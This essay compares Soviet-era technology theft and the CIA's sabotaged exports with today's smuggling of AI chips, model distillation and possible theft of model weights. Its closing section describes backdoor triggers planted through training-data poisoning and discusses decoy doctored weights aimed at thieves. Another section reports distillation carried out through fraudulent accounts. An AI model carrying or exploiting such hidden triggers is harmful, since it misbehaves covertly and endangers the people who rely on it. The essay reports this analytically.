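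Hanson's evidence that imports deepened dependence comes from the chemical industry. In one case, plant managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. The VPK's figures are consistent with his view. Between 1976 and 1980 the chemical industry received almost 4,000 pieces of Western hardware, the second most of the twelve industries, but ranked tenth in research savings. The makers of armour and electro-optics, whose products already equalled or surpassed Western ones in some areas, saved the most. The comparison is rough, because a chemical plant can use a machine without saving any research, but it suggests that stolen technology helped most where Soviet engineers were already strong.

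It is harder to show that copying caused the weakness, because Soviet industry also struggled with its more original designs. The Elbrus-1, a computer built in Moscow, borrowed ideas from an American Burroughs machine but was much more ambitious, with room for up to ten processors. One CIA source knew of only one Elbrus-1 that had even two processors. The analysts estimated that the Soviets built five to ten of the computers a year. If Soviet engineers had copied less, they would still have faced the same quotas and poor materials. Doctored goods may have added to these problems, which were serious even without sabotage.

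### Where copying worked

The fire-control radar of the American F-18 fighter is the best-documented success. Soviet engineers used documents about it to design radars that could detect aircraft flying below them despite echoes from the ground. They adopted American methods of component design, signal-processing algorithms and techniques for sharpening the radar picture. The aviation and radar industries estimated that this saved them five years and $55 million in research. These are again the users' own estimates, but they are more believable than the national totals because the engineers listed the methods they had taken.

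Soviet missile guidance benefited from a legal purchase. In the 1970s the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for grinding precision bearings. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) concluded that a few of the machines could supply all the high-quality bearings that Soviet missile designers needed, and sooner than Soviet industry could have done alone. The sale shows that the Soviets could absorb foreign technology when a favoured customer needed a small quantity of a product, though it is not evidence of what theft achieved.

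The same pattern held across the armed forces. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* (1988) judged that the Soviets had caught up or were closing in on many military technologies but remained well behind in computers. Theft probably saved the Soviets a few years on particular weapons, and perhaps five in the best cases. Nobody has produced a reliable estimate of the time it saved the computer industry as a whole.

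### Tightening the controls

Vetrov's papers made the loss of technology urgent in Washington. Weiss recalls that the CIA set up a Technology Transfer Intelligence Center and that the Pentagon created groups to assess the damage and find ways to tighten controls. In January 1983 President Reagan signed NSDD 75, a directive on relations with Moscow that stressed the control of technology.

In late 1981, the US Customs Service began Operation Exodus, in which inspectors searched outgoing cargo for goods without the necessary export licences. They seized hundreds of shipments in the first year. Exporters complained that inspectors without technical training delayed lawful orders over paperwork errors. The number of seizures is a poor measure of what Moscow lost, since some of the goods were probably never bound for the Soviet bloc and nobody knew how much had gone undetected.

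CoCom was harder to change because its members had to agree. During détente they had granted thousands of exceptions a year. The Bucy Report, an influential 1976 report for the Pentagon, had argued that the West should worry less about finished products and more about the know-how for making them. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its allies to adopt broader controls, even on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. In 1984 the members compromised on a new list that removed controls from many small computers, kept them on powerful ones, and added software.

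Tighter export controls did not always keep Western technology out of the Soviet Union. When Western governments restricted sales of electronics-grade silicon, the Soviets turned to smugglers, who also shipped finished chips to the Soviet bloc, perhaps as many as 100 million a year.

### The VAX computers

The interception of Richard Mueller's VAX computers in late 1983 was the best-known success of the new effort. The VAX was a powerful minicomputer that engineers could use to design chips or simulate missile flights. Mueller's network had bought the machines in the United States and sent them through front companies in South Africa and West Germany. Customs officers in West Germany and Sweden, the last stop before the Soviet Union, seized part of the cargo just before it could leave.

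Stephen Bryen, a Pentagon official responsible for trade security, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the authorities had recovered seven of the fifteen containers and that the rest had reached the Soviets. The magazine estimated that Moscow gained five years of research and development. That seems too high, because the first VAX computer had appeared in 1978 and the CIA still expected the Soviet lag in computing to grow more than a year after the seizures.

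### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The Soviets also obtained some equipment without using front companies. In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold them computer-controlled milling machines whose export CoCom prohibited. According to Galeev and Sastry, the Japanese trade ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control, and the Norwegian paperwork described Kongsberg's share as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software at the Soviet site from 1982 to 1984, when the campaign for tighter controls was well under way.

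Toshiba had turned the Soviets down before, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines, also in breach of CoCom's rules. The French government later argued that those machines only slightly exceeded CoCom's limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway.

The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers, and in 1987 American analysts found that Soviet submarines had advanced new propellers that made them much quieter. Lind and Mastanduno attribute the improvement to the sale. The machines probably helped, but how much is uncertain, because Soviet military intelligence had also obtained an acoustic analyser for work on quieter submarines. The United States imposed sanctions on the suppliers, a much harsher response than in earlier smuggling cases.

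### What the controls achieved

Two-thirds of Soviet orders went unmet each year, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense took as a sign that Western security measures worked. This is weak evidence, because the VPK's list was growing by about 15 percent a year and ministries could ask for more than they expected to get. Most of the figures also come from before the new measures could have had much effect.

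Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and he made the estimate before the controls were tightened. The effect of the later measures is even harder to isolate, because the expulsions, the doctored goods and the stricter controls all came within about three years, while the Soviet economy was already in trouble.

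The controls contributed to higher costs and delays, and helped keep the VAX containers from arriving. They do not explain the whole Soviet lag, which by the Pentagon's estimate was already 10–12 years in the mid-1970s. The strongest evidence for their effect is the supercomputer. The United States had barred sales of its largest computers since 1974, and Weiss writes that Line X never obtained the designs for a supercomputer. Soviet engineers could not build one unaided, so the ban kept Moscow from getting one.

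## How far the precedent fits smuggled AI chips and stolen model weights

Lind and Mastanduno's *Hard Then, Harder Now* is the fullest comparison between Soviet technology theft and China's efforts today. It draws on CoCom's record to assess American controls on AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. It uses the Farewell documents only once, as the basis for the Pentagon's estimate of how far the Soviets had narrowed the American lead in microelectronics. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that China will be harder to hold back, because it evades controls as the Soviets did and can also absorb the technology it obtains. Galeev and Sastry take the more hopeful view that CoCom, "for all intents and purposes", worked.

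Both comparisons concern export controls. Proposals to repeat the CIA's deception are hard to find, so how well the rest of the Farewell case applies to AI is largely an open question.

### How many chips reach China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers mostly carry chips designed by the American company Nvidia. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that through 2025 smugglers brought chips into China with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate, equivalent to 660,000 H100s, is about a third of China's total computing power for AI.

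The researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling had come to light, and got a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each one probably handled, and got a median of 700,000.

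That agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both estimates rely partly on the same reporting. Two cases, at the server maker Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged diversions, and neither has gone to trial. Customs figures offer some separate support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Gaps like this can have innocent causes, such as shipments that pass through a third country, but this one is large.

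China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, and by the median estimate it smuggled in about 660,000 more. If enforcement had halved the smuggling, China would have had 330,000 fewer, a cut of 18 percent in its total. The cut would have been about 10 percent with the low estimate for smuggling and 29 percent with the high one. Halving is a plausible target, since customs officers recovered seven of Richard Mueller's fifteen VAX containers in 1983. But legal sales matter too. Before April 2025, China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. These came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of what halving the smuggling would have removed.

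### Dummy servers and a hair dryer

The Super Micro case is the largest American prosecution for AI chip smuggling. Prosecutors allege that company employees directed $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes how the group allegedly fooled inspectors. In August 2025 Super Micro's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but according to the indictment these were non-working dummies and the real servers had already left for China. The indictment also describes a recording made that December, the day before a US Commerce Department inspection, in which Willy Sun, a broker from Taiwan, and several other people use a hair dryer to switch serial-number labels. Sun then allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant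 and answered the inspectors' questions.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

Other cases suggest that arrests have become more frequent but have not yet stopped the trade. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 advanced servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that in October the FBI arrested a California businessman whom it accuses of selling the Chinese government hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment.

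American policy has not been consistent. On 8 December 2025, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, 2026).

In November 2026, Washington tightened its controls with a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Until then, Chinese firms could usually rent abroad the chips they could not import,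 which Soviet institutes could never do. The rule may therefore matter more than any single arrest, if the Commerce Department can enforce it. In April, Lohn told a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that the department's export control bureau had too little money to track the shipments.

### What would a Vetrov reveal today?

The chip smugglers resemble Mueller much more than they do Line X officers. But Mueller signed his contracts in Moscow, while many of today's smugglers sell to whoever pays. According to Epoch AI, selling the chips is legal inside China, and black-market prices can reach one and a half or two times the manufacturer's. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites a New York Times investigation that found more than a dozen Chinese state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. But a state can buy on a black market without directing it, and nobody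 has shown that China has a central order book like the VPK's.

Vetrov's most valuable papers listed what Soviet industry still lacked. Such a list would be less useful now, because Nvidia's customers and competitors all know which chips China wants. An informant could still report who ends up with the chips, which shell companies are active and how many servers have arrived. A server count alone could narrow Epoch AI's range, whose top is more than five times its bottom. The informant would probably be a broker or an accountant. Prosecutors may already have one, since Sun's plea agreement obliges him to give them information if they ask.

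Expulsion would be nearly useless against the chip trade. France could expel 47 Soviets because they were foreign officials on its soil. The people in the chip cases are mostly private citizens, some living in the United States or Taiwan. Governments can arrest them or blacklist their companies, but American officials quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* say a new shell company takes "mere days" to set up, while exposing one can take years.

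Profit-seekers are easier to deter in one respect. An expelled Line X officer lost a comfortable posting and sometimes got another in East Berlin. A smuggler who is caught may go to prison, so a higher chance of detection should drive some smugglers out and raise the price the rest charge. Whether fewer chips would be smuggled depends on how much more Chinese buyers are willing to pay.

### Could the CIA doctor AI chips?

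The first condition, a current list of what the other side wants, is easy to meet. So is the second, a way to reach the buyers, since an agency could pose as a broker. It is less certain that sabotaged chips would pass the buyers' tests. No buyer could inspect every circuit in a modern chip, but engineers who run thousands of chips together watch for failures and can compare batches. If a fault ruined a training run, they might replace the bad servers within days, while a subtler fault would do less damage.

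The manufacturer's help would be the hardest to get. In the 1980s the CIA could alter a single machine on its way to a known Soviet buyer. Nvidia sells the same chips to customers worldwide, and smugglers take theirs from that supply. A flaw built in at the factory would also reach American companies and allies, so the CIA would have to intercept particular shipments. If the operation became public, foreign customers would wonder whether their own chips had been altered.

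Such doubts have already cost Nvidia sales in China. In summer 2025 China's internet regulator met Nvidia over "serious security issues" in the H20. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had found location tracking and a means of remote shutdown. Washington had lifted its ban on H20 sales that July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

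The accusation may have been partly a pretext. Lohn told the commission that Beijing wanted to promote Chinese chips even if that caused shortages, and that by April 2026 it had bought none of the newly permitted chips. Two members of Congress also made the suspicion easier to believe by proposing a law in 2025 to collect location data from exported chips.

Weiss had counted on this kind of distrust, and China did turn away legal chips, but black-market buyers seem to have been less worried. According to The Cipher Brief, The Information reported in December 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was training its next model on thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips. If the report is right, even public accusations of backdoors did not deter a buyer who needed the computing power. If distrust did spread, Chinese chipmakers could benefit most, because they would gain customers and experience.

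### Three ways to take a model

American officials and companies often use the phrase "stealing AI" for quite different things China does. The best-documented is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, copying its abilities but not its weights. Mahmood (2026) testified to a House committee in April for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda. His testimony, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, cited a report by the AI company Anthropic that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated over 16 million exchanges with its models. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, was responsible for more than 13 million of them.

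In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But Lohn said he was not certain that American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibited distillation.

Mahmood also argued that distillation probably explains why Chinese models stay so consistently a few months behind American ones. This inference is weak, because a country with fewer chips and access to the same published research might also lag by a steady margin. He conceded that it was hard to estimate how much distillation had sped up Chinese AI.

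In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had taken more than two thousand pages, including information on how Google runs its AI data centres. Mahmood says that a meeting with Chinese intelligence officers prompted the thefts, which would make Ding the closest modern match to Line X's recruits. He also warns that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degrees in China, and that Chinese law can compel its citizens to help the intelligence services. But one conviction is weak evidence about the loyalty of thousands of researchers. Lohn drew nearly the opposite policy lesson, arguing that the United States had helped China's recruiters by making foreign talent unwelcome.

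Theft of model weights is the least documented. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Mahmood told the committee that insiders believe it happens "regularly", but he named no case, and his source, a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, is evidence only of what insiders believe.

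Current defences are not good enough to rule out the theft of model weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND devised a five-level security scale for protecting weights. Level 3 should stop criminals but not a government's skilled hackers. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of stopping such hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, says the report placed both companies at or just below level 3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, says it placed them below level 3.

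The Farewell case is a reason not to take too much comfort from the absence of reported thefts of model weights. In the 1970s officials told Weiss that there was no evidence of an organised Soviet effort, and they were wrong. Stolen weights would be even harder to notice, because the owner keeps the original file. None of this is evidence that a theft has happened, but an informant inside Chinese intelligence could settle the question where a company's own security team might not.

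| What someone takes | Closest Soviet counterpart | What an informant could add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mueller's shipments of VAX computers | End users, shell companies, true quantities |
| Model outputs | Delegations that used permitted visits to learn more than their hosts intended | Who runs the accounts, and how much the copies depend on them |
| Trade secrets | William Bell's sale of radar documents | Clues to the identity of recruits |
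| Weights | None that is close | Whether any theft has succeeded |

### Do stolen weights pay better than stolen designs?

To make chips from a stolen design, a Soviet institute still needed pure materials, production equipment and people who knew how to use both. Stolen model weights require much less. Mahmood testified that a thief could use or adapt them immediately, without paying for training. The thief would still need software and engineers to run the model, but China's AI companies have plenty of both.

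Smuggled chips need little absorption either, because the buyer can install them without having to copy them. China's ability to absorb technology matters more when it tries to make its own chips. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which has produced advanced chips on older machines after losing access to the best Western ones, though with a much smaller share of usable chips. The Hoover Institution is more sceptical, arguing that although China uses American technology better than the Soviet Union did, similar organisational problems hold back innovation and the spread of imported technology. Even if this is right, those problems would do far more to preserve American chip factories' lead than to stop China from using stolen weights.

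Lohn expects AI to make know-how easier to steal. Stolen plans for a chipmaking machine are of limited use without the experience of the engineers who keep it running. As companies write that experience down so that AI systems can use it, hackers will be able to copy more of it. If Lohn is right, this would remove one of the main obstacles that Soviet industry faced in using stolen technology.

Stolen weights may well be less valuable than they seem, because the thief needs chips to run them. Export controls would therefore limit what China could do with a stolen model, though they would constrain a public service with millions of users much more than a hacking unit. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case would probably be enough to run several copies of a large model. The Soviet military also managed with few chips.

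Weights also lose their value quickly. In April 2026 Mahmood estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones, and Lohn estimated about half a year. Chinese companies let anyone download and run many of their models. If the lag is that short, stealing the weights of an American model already on sale would put China only about six or seven months ahead of its own developers' models.

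An unreleased model is a better target. Lohn's example was Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, which the company was withholding from general use in April. He said China could not test it from outside and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Even a few months with such a model could be very valuable to a hacking unit.

The last objection is that a thief cannot learn from the weights how to train the next model. They contain neither the training data nor the methods, so a country that relied on stolen weights would have to steal again each time, much as Soviet engineers copied one IBM series and then the next. But this dependence would be weaker than the Soviet one. With the weights on its own machines, a Chinese developer could train its own models on as much of the stolen model's output as it liked, a process called distillation, and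 the owner would have no accounts to block.

On balance, stolen weights would become useful much sooner than designs stolen in the Soviet era, but would stay useful for a much shorter time. The case for stealing them is strongest for unreleased models and for uses that need few chips, and weak for a country that mainly wants cheap models for wide use, which is how Lohn describes China's strategy.

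### Planted flaws in weights

Researchers have shown that tampering with a model's training data can give it a hidden trigger, which makes it misbehave in particular circumstances and work normally otherwise. Such flaws are very hard to find, and further training does not always remove them. In that respect, weights suit Weiss's method better than chips do.

The closest thing so far to doctored goods is a defense against copying. Lohn told the commission that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine to "poison" models that tried to copy the company's product. He cited a programmer's blog and gave no evidence that the routine had harmed any model.

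Doctoring weights for a thief would be harder. A company could not put the flaw in the model it sells without exposing its own customers, so it would have to prepare a decoy and hope that hackers took it instead of the real file. The hackers could catch a crude fake by comparing its answers with those of the public model. They could not do this if the decoy imitated an unreleased model, but that is also the model a company has most reason to keep out of reach. The danger to bystanders would remain, because a thief might run the doctored model in a hospital or a power grid, and anyone else who discovered the flaw's trigger could use it.
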